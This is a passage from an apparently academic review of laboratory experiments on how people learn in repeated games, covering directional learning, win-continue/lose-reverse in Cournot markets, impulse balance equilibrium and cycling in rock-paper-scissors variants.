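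Burton-Chellew and West use the box as a control, as a medical trial uses a placebo. If people who know about the others behave no differently from people who don't, then there is no need to assume concern for the others. They argue that anyone who thinks players in the ordinary game cooperate on purpose must also suppose that those players understand the game perfectly and that the similarity is a coincidence. But some ordinary players could be confused and others generous. An average that starts near half of the budget is also not very distinctive, since people who have no idea what to do will start there, and so will a mixture of selfish and generous people.

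Bayer and colleagues also compared a limited-information game with the standard one but reached a different conclusion. They found that simple learning cannot produce the patterns that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. They also dispute the common claim that confusion necessarily makes people look more cooperative than they are. In an earlier version of the work, *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Good Games* (2009), Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber estimated that learning accounts for 41% of the decline in contributions. As in the Oxford data, the overall path of contributions in their limited-information game resembled that in the standard game. The shortfall in what learning explains appeared only when they looked at how individuals' contributions declined.

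The 41% figure depends on their model of learning, and a better model might account for more. Even so, individual paths are a stronger test than averages, and this evidence suggests that a black-box experiment may reproduce the average decline without reproducing its causes.

The instructions may also have affected how participants learned. Those in the black-box condition were told that the box's function would stay the same for all 20 rounds and that it contained a random component. Someone who believes this has good reason to treat a single bad result as bad luck and to judge a contribution by its average payoff over several rounds. Players in the ordinary game are not told this. The black box may therefore make people less inclined to follow the last change in payoff, in which case the measured directional bias is too small. It could also make them more inclined to experiment, since they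 know nothing else about what the box does, and they did change their contributions more often than informed players.

The ordinary instructions are not neutral either. In the one worked example for the low-return game, all four players contributed 20 of their 40 coins and ended up with 52 each. This shows that everyone gains when everyone contributes, but not that a player would have earned more by contributing nothing. Players who took the example as a guide would start by contributing half of their budget, whereas players in the black box had no such example to follow.

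Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, acknowledge that critics could object that a black box is not the same game. They therefore kept the ordinary game and separated two kinds of feedback that experimenters normally give together: information about people's own payoffs and information about their groupmates' decisions. Based on 616 participants, they favoured learning from payoffs over conditional cooperation as an explanation. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* removed ignorance instead of adding it. Everyone knew the parameters, with R = 0.5, and some participants also received an explanation of the optimal strategies. If contributions came mainly from confusion, the explanation should have changed them, but the study concludes that confusion cannot explain how people contribute.

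## Experiments in which players know the game or the market

Experiments with informed players can test Selten's learning direction theory, which black-box experiments cannot. Researchers have also looked for win-continue, lose-reverse in market experiments, where participants often know little about demand but can see what their rivals do.

### When to stop cooperating

Selten and Stoecker had 35 students each play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 145, while the cooperator lost 50. Both players knew that the game would stop after ten rounds. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in round ten, so nobody can lose future cooperation by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In equilibrium, both players therefore defect in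 every round.

The students first learned to cooperate and then learned when to stop cooperating. In 89 of the last 90 games, both players cooperated for at least four rounds in a row, and once that cooperation ended, neither cooperated again. The average round in which players planned to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th, counting a plan never to defect as round 11. It fell in all six groups of players.

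The model describes each player with three probabilities. Selten and Stoecker estimated these for each of 34 players from the first 20 games, and the last column shows the averages.

| What happened in the last game | Change of plan | Probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent defected first | One round sooner | α | 0.50 |
| Both defected in the same round | One round sooner | β | 0.29 |
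| The player defected first | One round later | γ | 0.31 |

After every game, the model allows players to keep their plans or change them in one direction, but not in the other. Only 21 of 585 reactions, or 3.6%, went in the excluded direction. If players had drawn their planned round at random from rounds 7 to 10 in every game, about 22% of reactions would have gone in that direction.

The comparison slightly overstates the model's success, because a player who never changes plan also counts as fitting the model, and four players kept the same plan throughout the last 13 games. In addition, the opponent defected first in 198 of 621 cases, so the player's own plan never showed in play. Players revealed their plan in their written reasons in 84 of these cases, and Selten and Stoecker estimated the other 114, partly from what the player had written in earlier games. If these estimates were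 biased towards the player's previous plan, they would hide some wrong moves.

In a stricter test, Selten and Stoecker used estimates for each player from the first 20 games to predict who would shift most in the last five. The predicted and actual rankings were positively correlated in all five groups they could test, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, but only three of these were statistically significant.

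### Whether cooperation would have disappeared

Long-run behavior depends on the relative sizes of the three probabilities. When two players have planned to defect in different rounds, the one who defects first tends to plan a later defection next time, and the other tends to plan an earlier one. When they have planned the same round, both tend to plan an earlier one. Selten and Stoecker calculated what would happen in a very large population whose members all had the same probabilities and at first planned never to defect.

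Cooperation survives if α is below a critical value slightly less than γ − β, with nearly everyone planning to defect in rounds 8 to 10. Above that value, nearly everyone ends up planning to defect in the first three rounds. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, for example, cooperation survives at α = 0.264 and collapses at α = 0.265.

The average estimates are well inside the region of collapse, since α is 0.50 and γ − β is just 0.02. Only eight of the 34 players had an α below their own γ − β.

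In a small group, cooperation collapses whatever the exact values, provided that every player sometimes reacts to being second or to a tie. The player who plans to defect latest is never the first to defect, and so may move the plan to an earlier round but never to a later one. The latest planned defection in the group can therefore only move earlier, and it eventually reaches round one.

But not every player reacted. Three students cooperated to the end on principle, and at least two of them belonged to the group whose planned end of cooperation stayed latest, at an average of round 9 in the final game. Selten and Stoecker also suspected that their result for small groups might not hold if players occasionally move in the excluded direction, as these students did. Cooperation might then settle at a stable length instead of disappearing.

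Cooperation was unravelling slowly over the 25 games. The round in which players planned to stop cooperating moved earlier by an average of about 0.15 rounds per game. At that pace, it would have taken more than 40 further games to reach round one. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a persistent deviation from slow convergence.

Nagel and Tang (1998), in *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, studied a similar decision for longer. In the centipede game, a pot of money grows by about 40% at each step, and two players decide when to take it. In this version, player A secretly picks an odd number up to 13, and player B secretly picks an even number up to 14. Whoever picks the lower number gets about 80% of the pot at that step. Reasoning backwards again leads to taking the money at the first step.

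Sixty people played 100 rounds in five sessions, with opponents changing at random. Players A picked 1, and players B picked 2, less than 1% of the time. The most common choices were 7 to 10, and no session moved clearly towards equilibrium.

Learning direction theory may explain why play did not unravel. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who takes the pot first may suspect that waiting would have earned more. Players who took the pot at step 3 picked a higher number next time in 86% of cases. Such reactions raise choices again whenever they get low. However, each session had only six players on each side, so the same people met many times, and Nagel and Tang accept that some may have cooperated deliberately.

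### Right directions without collusion

Learning direction theory and win-continue, lose-reverse predict different outcomes in a Cournot market. If firms always move towards their best reply, they can settle only at the Nash equilibrium. Huck and colleagues proved that two firms following win-continue, lose-reverse end up close to collusion, and their simulations gave the same result for up to ten firms.

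In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) put 120 people into markets of four firms for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Each firm would produce 12.4 units under collusion, 19.8 at the Nash equilibrium and 24.75 under perfect competition, where the price equals the unit cost. Some participants knew the demand and cost conditions and had a calculator that showed the best reply to any output by the others. Others knew almost nothing about the market, and some saw only their own profit.

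Participants who could see their rivals' outputs and profits competed harder, because some of them imitated the most successful firm. Those who knew more about demand and costs competed less. In the version published in 1999, the win-continue, lose-reverse rule predicted the direction of about 80% of choices, but output was not near the collusive level.

These two findings are compatible because the rule produces collusion only when firms move together. At the Nash equilibrium, a firm that cuts its output by one unit on its own loses 1 in profit, but a one-unit cut by any rival raises its profit by 19.8. Each firm's profit thus depends mostly on what the other three do. If each firm follows the rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four follow it in only 41% of rounds.

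A random device made it even harder for the firms to move together. It stopped each firm from changing its output in a third of rounds, so all four were free to change in only 20% of rounds. A firm that was stopped in one round also had no change to continue or reverse in the next. The device is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because Huck and colleagues report that behaviour did not differ significantly in another experiment without it.

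Some of the 80% may also come from participants who followed a different rule. Suppose a firm cuts its output from 25 to 23 while its three rivals make 20 each. Its profit rises from 350 to 368, so under win-continue, lose-reverse it cuts again. A participant who used the calculator to find the best reply, 19.5, would also cut again, but would stop near the Nash equilibrium. The two rules often agree above the equilibrium, so a high rate of correct directions there does not imply that firms will go on to collude.

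### Markets that run for 1,200 rounds

Forty rounds may also have been too few. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds so that 72 students could play 1,200 rounds in under two hours. The students played in markets of two or three firms and changed partners after every 400 rounds. They did not know the profit formula, but they knew that it was the same for all firms and never changed, and they saw each firm's output and profit after every round.

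Customers in these markets spent 120 in total however much the firms produced, and each unit cost 10 to make. Together, the firms therefore earned the most by producing the minimum allowed, 0.1 units. The table compares the median output per firm with the theoretical outcomes.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Collusion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
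| Rounds 1 to 50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1 to 400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401 to 800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801 to 1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

Competition was fierce in the first 50 rounds. Output then fell to the Nash equilibrium level and kept falling without pausing there. Most pairs came close to full collusion, but mean output in the last 400 rounds was 1.34, so some pairs did not. Three-firm markets varied more, and their median output ended between the Nash equilibrium and collusive levels.

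Friedman and colleagues estimated how much each of three rules contributed to changes in output. The first two rows of the next table show how far a firm moved towards its rivals' output in one round, as a percentage of the gap. The last row shows by how many units a firm changed its output in the direction indicated by the win-continue, lose-reverse rule.

| Rule | Two firms, first 50 rounds | Two firms, last 50 rounds | Three firms, first 50 rounds | Three firms, last 50 rounds |
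|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the highest output | 59% | 10% | 66% | 0% |
| Match the rivals' average | 1% | 32% | −5% | 56% |
| Win-continue, lose-reverse | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

In two-firm markets, people followed win-continue, lose-reverse just as strongly when they were competing fiercely as when they were colluding, so the rule alone cannot explain the shift from competition to collusion. During that shift, people stopped imitating the highest output, which was also the most profitable while the price exceeded the cost, and started matching their rivals' average.

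Friedman and colleagues attribute the collusion to the combination of matching and win-continue, lose-reverse. Matching brings firms to the same output but does not determine which one. Once firms move together, a joint cut raises everyone's profit, and win-continue, lose-reverse leads them to cut again. Matching thus provides the coordination that was missing in the four-firm experiment. When Friedman and colleagues simulated firms that used all three rules with the strengths estimated from the last 50 rounds, the median output was 0.37 for two firms and 2.06 for three, close to the observed figures. However, they chose the rate of random errors to fit the data.

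Learning direction theory predicts behaviour poorly in these markets. Once both firms in a pair produce less than 3 units, but still more than a tiny amount, each firm's best reply is to produce more than its rival. People moving towards better replies would have started raising output at that point, but the participants kept cutting it. They also never learned where the equilibrium was. In a paid quiz, twelve people from two-firm markets were asked whether producing 3 or 6 units would earn more against a rival producing 3, and none gave the right answer, which was 3.

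Participants understood some of the incentives, which complicates any explanation based purely on past payoffs. All twelve knew that a firm could gain by producing more while its rival colluded, and collusion often collapsed in the last few rounds before a change of partners. Neither the win-continue, lose-reverse rule nor matching would make people defect because the end is near. Pairs also became faster at restoring collusion after a defection, taking 68 rounds on average in the first 400 rounds and 14 in the last 400. Matching a rival who expands also punishes that rival, whether or not people intend it, and some participants may have come to rely on this.

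In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment on this experiment, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated it in Heidelberg with markets of two and four firms that stayed together for all 1,200 rounds. They used the same demand and costs as in the 40-round experiment. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained collusion, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium.

Firms did not collude permanently in any of the six four-firm markets. In one market, output came close to the collusive level around round 800 and then rose again. Average output per firm in the last 400 rounds was 22.2 units, still above the Nash equilibrium of 19.8, and the downward trend had stopped after about 600 rounds, so more time would probably not have led to collusion. Colluding would have raised each firm's profit by 56% over the Nash equilibrium, compared with only 12.5% in the two-firm markets, so the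 lack of permanent collusion cannot be explained by a reward too small to notice.

The simulations of win-continue, lose-reverse conflict most clearly with the behaviour of real groups over the effect of the number of firms. Identical firms that follow the rule collude in simulated markets of any size up to ten firms, but in the laboratory sustained collusion was common with two firms, uncommon with three and absent with four. This is probably because people find it harder to coordinate with several rivals. A firm that wants to match three rivals who are acting differently can only aim for their average, and one imitator who expands can lead the others to expand too.

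### When everyone corrects at once

Threshold public goods games test learning direction theory in more detail, because the right direction changes from round to round. Alberti and colleagues analysed eight versions, with 290 participants in fixed groups of five over 25 rounds. In the basic version, each player had 55 tokens. If the group contributed at least 125 in total, each member received 50 tokens. If the group fell short, players got their contributions back in some versions and lost them in others.

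The theory's prediction depends on how the last round went.

- If the group fell short and a player could have profitably made up the difference alone, that player should contribute more.
- If the group contributed too much, its members should contribute less.
- If the group fell hopelessly short and there is no refund, members should also contribute less.
- If the group hit the threshold exactly, members should repeat their contributions.

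Players broadly behaved this way. In the versions with a refund, players who had missed an opportunity raised their contributions 51% of the time and lowered them 10%. When the group had contributed too much, players lowered their contributions 38% of the time and raised them 12%. After an exact hit, 73% repeated their contributions.

Much of this could be chance, because people contribute little on average in rounds that fall short, which leaves them more room to raise their contribution than to lower it. Alberti and colleagues therefore simulated players who kept their contribution half of the time and otherwise picked a new one at random. The table shows the percentage of changes that went in the predicted direction.

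| Version | Fell short: people | Fell short: random players | Too much: people | Too much: random players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 tokens, refund | 82% | 69% | 76% | 64% |
| 55 tokens, no refund | 78% | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| 30 tokens, refund | 91% | 61% | 82% | 90% |

With 55 tokens and a refund, people changed their contributions in the right direction clearly more often than random players in both situations. Without a refund, they did so only slightly more often after contributing too much. With 30 tokens, 82% of people's changes after an excess were in the right direction, compared with 90% for random players. Five people with 30 tokens each can exceed 125 only if they contribute nearly everything, so almost any new contribution will be lower.

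Groups in these games often miss the equilibria in which they provide the good, which require total contributions to equal the threshold exactly. Alberti and colleagues estimated that people who could have done better with a different contribution moved about a quarter of the way towards the best one. If a group of five contributes 8 tokens too many, each member could have contributed 8 less, so each cuts 2. Together they cut 10, which leaves the group 2 short. Each then adds half a token, which puts the group half a token over.

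In this example the swings get smaller, so contributions approach equilibrium, but the group loses the whole reward every time it ends up slightly short. A simulation along these lines predicted that groups with 55 tokens would succeed in 59% of rounds, with or without a refund. Real groups succeeded in 55% with a refund and 50% without. For groups with 30 tokens, the simulation predicted 57% with a refund and 26% without, and real groups succeeded in 61% and 16%.

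Each of these players works out the right direction, but they fail because each assumes that the others will stay put. In the earlier example, reasoning as learning direction theory describes kept Ann from misreading how other people's moves had affected her last payoff. That reasoning does not prevent failure when everyone in a group makes the same correction at the same time.

### Noisy payoffs

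In most of these experiments, the same choices always paid the same amounts. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth varied only whether payoffs were fixed or random. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 10.5 cents if both cooperated and 7.5 cents if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 17.5 cents and the cooperator earned half a cent. Some participants received these amounts directly. Others received a lottery ticket with the same average value, so mutual cooperation, for instance, gave each player a separate 10.5% chance of winning a dollar. Players always saw what their opponents had done.

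When 172 people played 200 rounds with a new partner each time, random payoffs slowed the decline of cooperation. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds when the payoffs were certain, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when they were lotteries.

Anyone who learns from payoffs would learn slowly here. Suppose a player cooperates in one round and defects in the next, and the partner in each round cooperates. When payoffs are certain, the player always earns 7 cents more by defecting. With lotteries, the two rounds bring the same result 76% of the time, usually nothing, and when the results differ, defection looks better only 64% of the time. Cooperation therefore lasts longer with lotteries, but it eventually falls to the same low level, so the noise slows convergence without causing a persistent deviation.

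Noise had the opposite effect when partners stayed together. In a second experiment, 198 people played 20 ten-round games, as in the experiment by Selten and Stoecker. When payoffs were certain, cooperation in the first round rose from 61% in the first game to 93% in the last. With lotteries, it rose only from 40% to 48%, which was not significant. The lottery groups started lower, but the difference remained among sessions that started at the same level.

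The opposite effects are good evidence that noise acts on learning. If people simply disliked the risk of cooperating for a lottery ticket, noise would have reduced cooperation in both experiments. Bereby-Meyer and Roth also ran a version in which players received their payoffs with certainty but still saw the results of irrelevant lotteries. These players behaved like the others whose payoffs were certain, so the extra information does not explain the effect of noise.

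Players reacted to luck even when they could see it was luck. After both players had cooperated, 83% of those who won their lottery cooperated again, compared with 68% of those who lost. In Izquierdo and Izquierdo's simulated markets, price shocks that hit each firm separately destroyed collusion in a similar way. In both cases, noise that affected partners separately moved them towards the equilibrium of the one-round game.

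The result does not support directional learning in particular. Bereby-Meyer and Roth explain it with classical reinforcement, which is hard to distinguish from directional learning when there are only two actions. Players whose payoffs were certain also responded strongly to their partner's last action, a response that neither simple rule includes.

### How little a correct direction proves

In the bidding experiment of Selten and colleagues, random bids would have fitted learning direction theory about two thirds of the time. Random choices can also fit the win-continue, lose-reverse rule. Consider a firm that picks its output at random from a range centred on the most profitable level, while its rivals keep their output fixed. If its last change lowered its profit, its current output is probably near one end of the range. The rule then predicts a move back towards the middle, and the next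 random choice will probably be in that direction. Overall, the rule predicts the direction of two thirds of this firm's changes, even though the firm learns nothing. If rivals also change their output, the figure falls towards one half. A success rate of 80% in a Cournot market is therefore better than chance, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

Statistical estimates can also suggest that players follow win-continue, lose-reverse when they don't. Friedman and colleagues simulated pairs of firms that nearly always made the best reply to their rival's last output and never followed win-continue, lose-reverse. They analysed these data as they had analysed their real data, without allowing for best replies, and found a highly significant step of 0.177 for win-continue, lose-reverse. Their estimate for real pairs was 0.18. The estimates alone could not rule out that real participants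 were making best replies, but the quiz and the observed choices give good reason to think they were not, so the match is probably a coincidence.

One remedy is to compare people who made the same choice but had different experiences. Among players in the centipede experiment who picked 9, those who took the pot first chose a higher number next time in 29% of cases and a lower one in 9%. Those who lost the pot to a lower number went higher in 13% of cases and lower in 38%. People who chose at random would show no difference, since both groups had the same room to move. Some of the difference may come from pooling sessions in which people generally chose high numbers with sessions in which they chose low ones, but the comparison is stronger evidence for learning direction theory than a simple count of correct moves. It still does not show whether players followed the theory or chose the best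 reply to their opponent's last choice, because that reply is also lower after losing the pot.

To separate the rules, experimenters need situations in which the rules predict different behavior. One arises when firms have together cut output below the Nash equilibrium. Learning direction theory then predicts that they will expand, while win-continue, lose-reverse predicts that they will cut further. In the 1,200-round markets, people often faced this situation and kept cutting, but they could also see and match their rivals, so matching could also explain the cuts. If firms saw only their own profit in an equally long market, they could not match anyone, and any collusion would have to come from win-continue, lose-reverse or a very similar rule.

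## Experiments on games whose only equilibrium is mixed

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, a player's choices depend only on the opponent's payoffs. So if A's prize for matching on heads in matching pennies rises from 1 coin to 3, A should still show heads half the time. But when B shows heads, A misses out on 4 coins by showing tails (losing 1 instead of winning 3). When B shows tails, A misses out on only 2 coins by showing heads. If A learns from missed payoffs, as in learning direction theory, A will show heads more often.

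### Impulse balance equilibrium

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, derive an exact prediction from this reaction. After each round, a player receives an impulse towards the other action only if it would have given a higher payoff, and the size of the impulse is the payoff missed. In impulse balance equilibrium, each player's expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

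Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A's impulses balance when

4 × (1 − a) × b = 2 × a × (1 − b)

The left side is the pull towards heads, from rounds in which A shows tails and B heads. The right side is the pull towards tails. B misses 2 coins whenever the coins match, so B's impulses balance when

2 × a × b = 2 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The second equation simplifies to a + b = 1, and the first then gives a/(1 − a) = √2. A therefore shows heads 59% of the time, compared with 50% in Nash equilibrium, and B shows heads 41% of the time, compared with 33%.

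Selten and Chmura also count losses double, where a loss is any shortfall below the secure payoff, the most that a player can guarantee with a single action. A player who suffers a loss has two reasons for regret, because the other action would have paid more and the player could have been certain of avoiding the shortfall. In matching pennies, either action can lose a coin, so the secure payoff is −1. Nobody ever gets less than that, so the rule has no effect.

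It does have an effect in the fourth of Selten and Chmura's games. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 7, 4 | 0, 11 |
| Down | 5, 6 | 9, 2 |

Player 1 can secure 5 by choosing Down, and player 2 can secure 4 by choosing Left. Each outcome gives one of the players an impulse.

| Outcome | Impulse | Payoff missed | Loss, counted again | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
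| Up, Left | Player 2 towards Right | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Up, Right | Player 1 towards Down | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Down, Left | Player 1 towards Up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Down, Right | Player 2 towards Left | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If p is the probability of Up and q the probability of Left, the balance equations are

14 × p × (1 − q) = 2 × (1 − p) × q

7 × p × q = 6 × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Impulse balance predicts Up 26% of the time and Left 71%, while Nash equilibrium predicts 36% and 82%. The students who played this game chose Up 29% of the time and Left 74%, much closer to the impulse balance prediction.

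This success depends on the extra weight given to losses. If losses counted only once, the impulses would be 7, 9, 2 and 4, and the solution would be 26% Up and 62% Left, slightly further from the students' choices than Nash equilibrium is.

### Twelve games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura ran twelve such games with 864 students at the University of Bonn. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, always in the same role, against opponents drawn at random from a group of four. Players knew both sides' payoffs and saw the opponent's choice after each round, so they had all the information that learning direction theory requires.

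In six of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total, so they could not both gain by cooperating. The table shows the results for five of these games, in per cent. In the sixth, equilibrium play is close to even mixing and the predictions hardly differ.

| Game | Up: Nash | Up: impulse balance | Up: observed | Left: Nash | Left: impulse balance | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
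| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 91 | 58 | 69 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 | 22 | 73 | 49 | 53 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 20 | 91 | 77 | 79 |
| 4 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 82 | 71 | 74 |
| 5 | 36 | 30 | 33 | 73 | 63 | 66 |

In all five games, Player 2 chose Left less often than in Nash equilibrium but more often than impulse balance predicts. The observed frequency was always closer to the impulse balance prediction, though in the first game it was 11 percentage points above it.

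Selten and Chmura made each of the other six games from one of the first six by adding a constant to player 1's payoffs in the Right column and to player 2's in the Up row. This leaves every missed payoff unchanged, so the Nash equilibrium stays the same. Impulse balance would also stay the same if losses counted only once, so comparing the two games in each pair tests the loss weight.

In the partner of the fourth game, the constant is 2. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 0 after Up and Right, which is 3 below the secure payoff instead of 5. Because player 1 has less to regret, impulse balance predicts that player 1 will choose Up 30% of the time instead of 26%. The observed frequency rose from 29% to 37%. Impulse balance predicts a rise in Up for all six pairs, and it rose in five.

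Player 2's choices support the loss weight less well. In the first pair, Left should have become 5 points more common but became 13 points less common. The partner games also let players gain by cooperating, and students in a pilot experiment with a game of this type often reported trying to cooperate. The increase in Up may therefore have causes other than loss aversion.

### The ranking and its correction

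Selten and Chmura compared five predictions of average behaviour. Besides Nash equilibrium, impulse balance and logit equilibrium, in which players make costly errors less often than cheap ones, they included two based on small samples. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven of the opponents' choices and chooses the best reply to them. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls six payoffs from each action and chooses the action with the higher total. Their ranking, from best to worst, was:

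1. Impulse balance
2. Payoff sampling
3. Action sampling
4. Logit equilibrium
5. Nash equilibrium

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

Part of this ranking came from calculation errors. *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games"* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2009) reanalysed the data and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst, while the other four concepts perform about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in a reply that shares the original paper's title.

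The corrections also changed the estimated amount of error in logit equilibrium. Selten and Chmura had reported a best-fitting error parameter ν of about 0.11, which implies so little error that logit equilibrium nearly coincides with Nash equilibrium. The corrected estimates listed in the reply, for these and other games, are all at least 0.28. More error makes a large difference to the fit. In the fourth game, ν = 1 gives 27% Up and 73% Left, which is closer to the observed 29% and 74% than the impulse balance prediction is.

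The reply still reports some differences among the four after the corrections. Impulse balance did better than the two sampling concepts in the partner games and worse in the constant-sum games, but the overall difference was not significant. Both sampling concepts did better than logit equilibrium over all the games combined, though for action sampling the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Impulse balance was significantly better than logit equilibrium only in the partner games. The firmest result is that all four did better than Nash equilibrium in both types of game.

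Brunner and colleagues also question how much of impulse balance's success comes from the loss weight. In other experiments, they found that the other three concepts did better than impulse balance once they added loss aversion to them. According to the reply, this does not hold in the Bonn data, where adding loss aversion makes both sampling concepts and Nash equilibrium fit worse and makes no overall difference to logit equilibrium. Loss aversion therefore does not generally improve the other concepts. But impulse balance needs it, as the fourth game shows, so its good fit supports the combination of missed payoffs and loss aversion more than missed payoffs alone.

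Whether impulse balance has no adjustable parameters also depends on the loss weight. Selten and Chmura fitted the error parameter and the size of the payoff samples to the twelve games, but not the factor of two for losses. This gives impulse balance a real advantage, because it had fewer chances to fit by luck. But its fit was not quite a prediction made in advance, because Selten and Chmura developed the concept using two pilot games in which counting losses double had already improved the fit.

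The similar performance of the four concepts weakens the case for directional learning in particular. All four allow a player's own payoffs to affect that player's choices, an effect that Nash equilibrium wrongly rules out in these games. They attribute the effect to different causes, such as regret, small samples or random error, but average choice frequencies in these games barely distinguish between those causes.

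### Learning rules round by round

Individual choices from one round to the next offer a better chance of telling the reasons apart. Selten and Chmura's impulse balance equilibrium describes only where play settles, not how these choices change. In *Learning in experimental 2×2 games*, Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2011) therefore tested several learning rules on both average and individual behaviour.

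In one of these, impulse-matching learning, players add up the impulses towards each action and choose each action in proportion to its total. Suppose player 2 in the fourth game chooses Left 71% of the time. Up is then the better choice in 71% of rounds, and its total grows on average by 0.71 × 2 = 1.42 per round, while Down's grows by 0.29 × 14 = 4.06. Player 1 therefore chooses Up 1.42 / (1.42 + 4.06) ≈ 26% of the time, as in impulse balance equilibrium.

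Chmura and colleagues compared impulse-matching learning with action-sampling learning, reinforcement learning and self-tuning experience-weighted attraction (EWA). In EWA, players respond both to the payoffs they received and to those they missed. The self-tuning version adjusts the weights as the player gains experience. Simulated players who used impulse-matching or action-sampling learning reproduced the average frequencies well, but self-tuning EWA best predicted individuals' next choices, followed by impulse-matching.

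Missed payoffs thus seem to matter for individual choices, but a purely directional rule is not the best description of those choices. The result also shows that a rule can produce the right averages without being the best account of how people choose.

### Stable and unstable equilibria

The win-continue, lose-reverse rule leads to widening cycles around the equilibrium of matching pennies. Fictitious play, in which players respond to the opponent's past choices, also cycles in some games with more than two actions and approaches equilibrium in others. Experimenters can therefore also test for learning by comparing two games that have the same Nash equilibrium but in which learning should have different effects.

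Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, built two such games from rock-paper-scissors by adding a fourth action, called Dumb because it is never the best reply to any single action. Rock, paper and scissors each earn 20 against Dumb, while Dumb earns 90 against each of them and nothing against itself. The games differ in what the three original actions earn against each other.

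| | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable game | 150 | 60 | 0 |
| Unstable game | 120 | 90 | 0 |

In both games, players in Nash equilibrium choose Dumb half the time and rock, paper and scissors one sixth of the time each. Under fictitious play that gives more weight to recent rounds, players approach this equilibrium in the stable game. In the unstable game, they eventually stop choosing Dumb and cycle through the other three actions. A tie in the unstable game pays more than the average of a win and a loss, so an action remains fairly profitable as it becomes popular, and the swings in play grow.

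Cason and colleagues had 144 students play one of the games for 80 rounds against randomly chosen opponents, at one of two pay rates, with the high rate two and a half times the low one. The table shows how often the students chose Dumb.

| | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stable game | 42% | 38% |
| Unstable game | 37% | 26% |

Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in all four cases. Logit equilibrium allows any frequency between 25% and 50%, but it predicts the same frequency in both games and a higher one when pay is higher, because errors then cost more. In the unstable game, higher pay lowered the frequency. Only the learning theory predicts this, because in that theory people who respond more strongly to payoffs are pushed further into the cycle.

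However, the theory predicted that the frequency of Dumb would fall towards zero in the unstable game, but it tended to rise over the 80 rounds. People also did not seem sensitive enough to payoffs to produce the cycle. When Cason and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, the estimated sensitivity was far below the level at which the equilibrium becomes unstable.

Players in the unstable game with high pay showed some sign of not settling down. Before each round, players stated how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. In the unstable game with high pay, these beliefs changed by only 2% less from round to round in the second half of the session than in the first, compared with 20% to 27% less in the other three conditions.

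### Cycles behind ordinary averages

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, found clearer cycles. They had 128 students in Montreal play three-action games whose best replies form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Partners stayed together for 100 rounds. Each player saw the full history of both players' choices and their own payoffs, but not their partner's payoffs.

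In the unstable game, the equilibrium frequencies of the three actions are 28%, 33% and 39%. Players averaged 29%, 36% and 35% when pay was low and 31%, 35% and 34% when it was high. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins describe this as close to equilibrium. But two players who cycle through the best replies choose each action a third of the time, and the averages at high pay are closer to equal thirds than to the equilibrium.

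In every version of the game, players chose the best reply to their partner's last action more often than they would have if they had been mixing independently. This tendency grew stronger over time in the unstable games and weaker in the stable ones, as learning theory predicts. However, the differences were small, and over all 100 rounds players cycled about as much in the stable games as in the unstable ones.

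Fixed partners had good reason to avoid such patterns, since each could have exploited the other's patterns. Selten and Chmura suggest that repeated play against the same opponent might bring people closer to equilibrium for this reason. It evidently did not in Montreal, though players who could not see their partner's payoffs may have found it harder to predict what the partner would do. Researchers disagree about whether more skilled players avoid patterns. Cason and colleagues cite one study in which professional athletes learned to play the equilibrium in the laboratory and another in which professionals did no better than students.

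These experiments show two kinds of departure from Nash equilibrium. In Bonn, average frequencies differed from equilibrium by as much as 35 percentage points, and the largest gap was in the game paired with the first. In Montreal, the averages were only a few points from equilibrium, but the choices were partly predictable.

It is uncertain how long either kind of deviation would last. Selten and Chmura found that Nash equilibrium fitted the data somewhat better in the second hundred rounds than in the first, though it remained the worst of the five concepts. Slow learning may therefore explain some of the gap between Nash equilibrium and the play observed in Bonn.

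### Reacting to the last round or to beliefs

The win-continue, lose-reverse rule cannot explain the Montreal cycles because it applies only to choices on a scale, and the actions in this game form a circle. Learning direction theory also assumes a scale, but its central idea, that players react to missed payoffs, still applies. In this game, players who react this way choose the best reply to their partner's last action, which is the pattern in the data.

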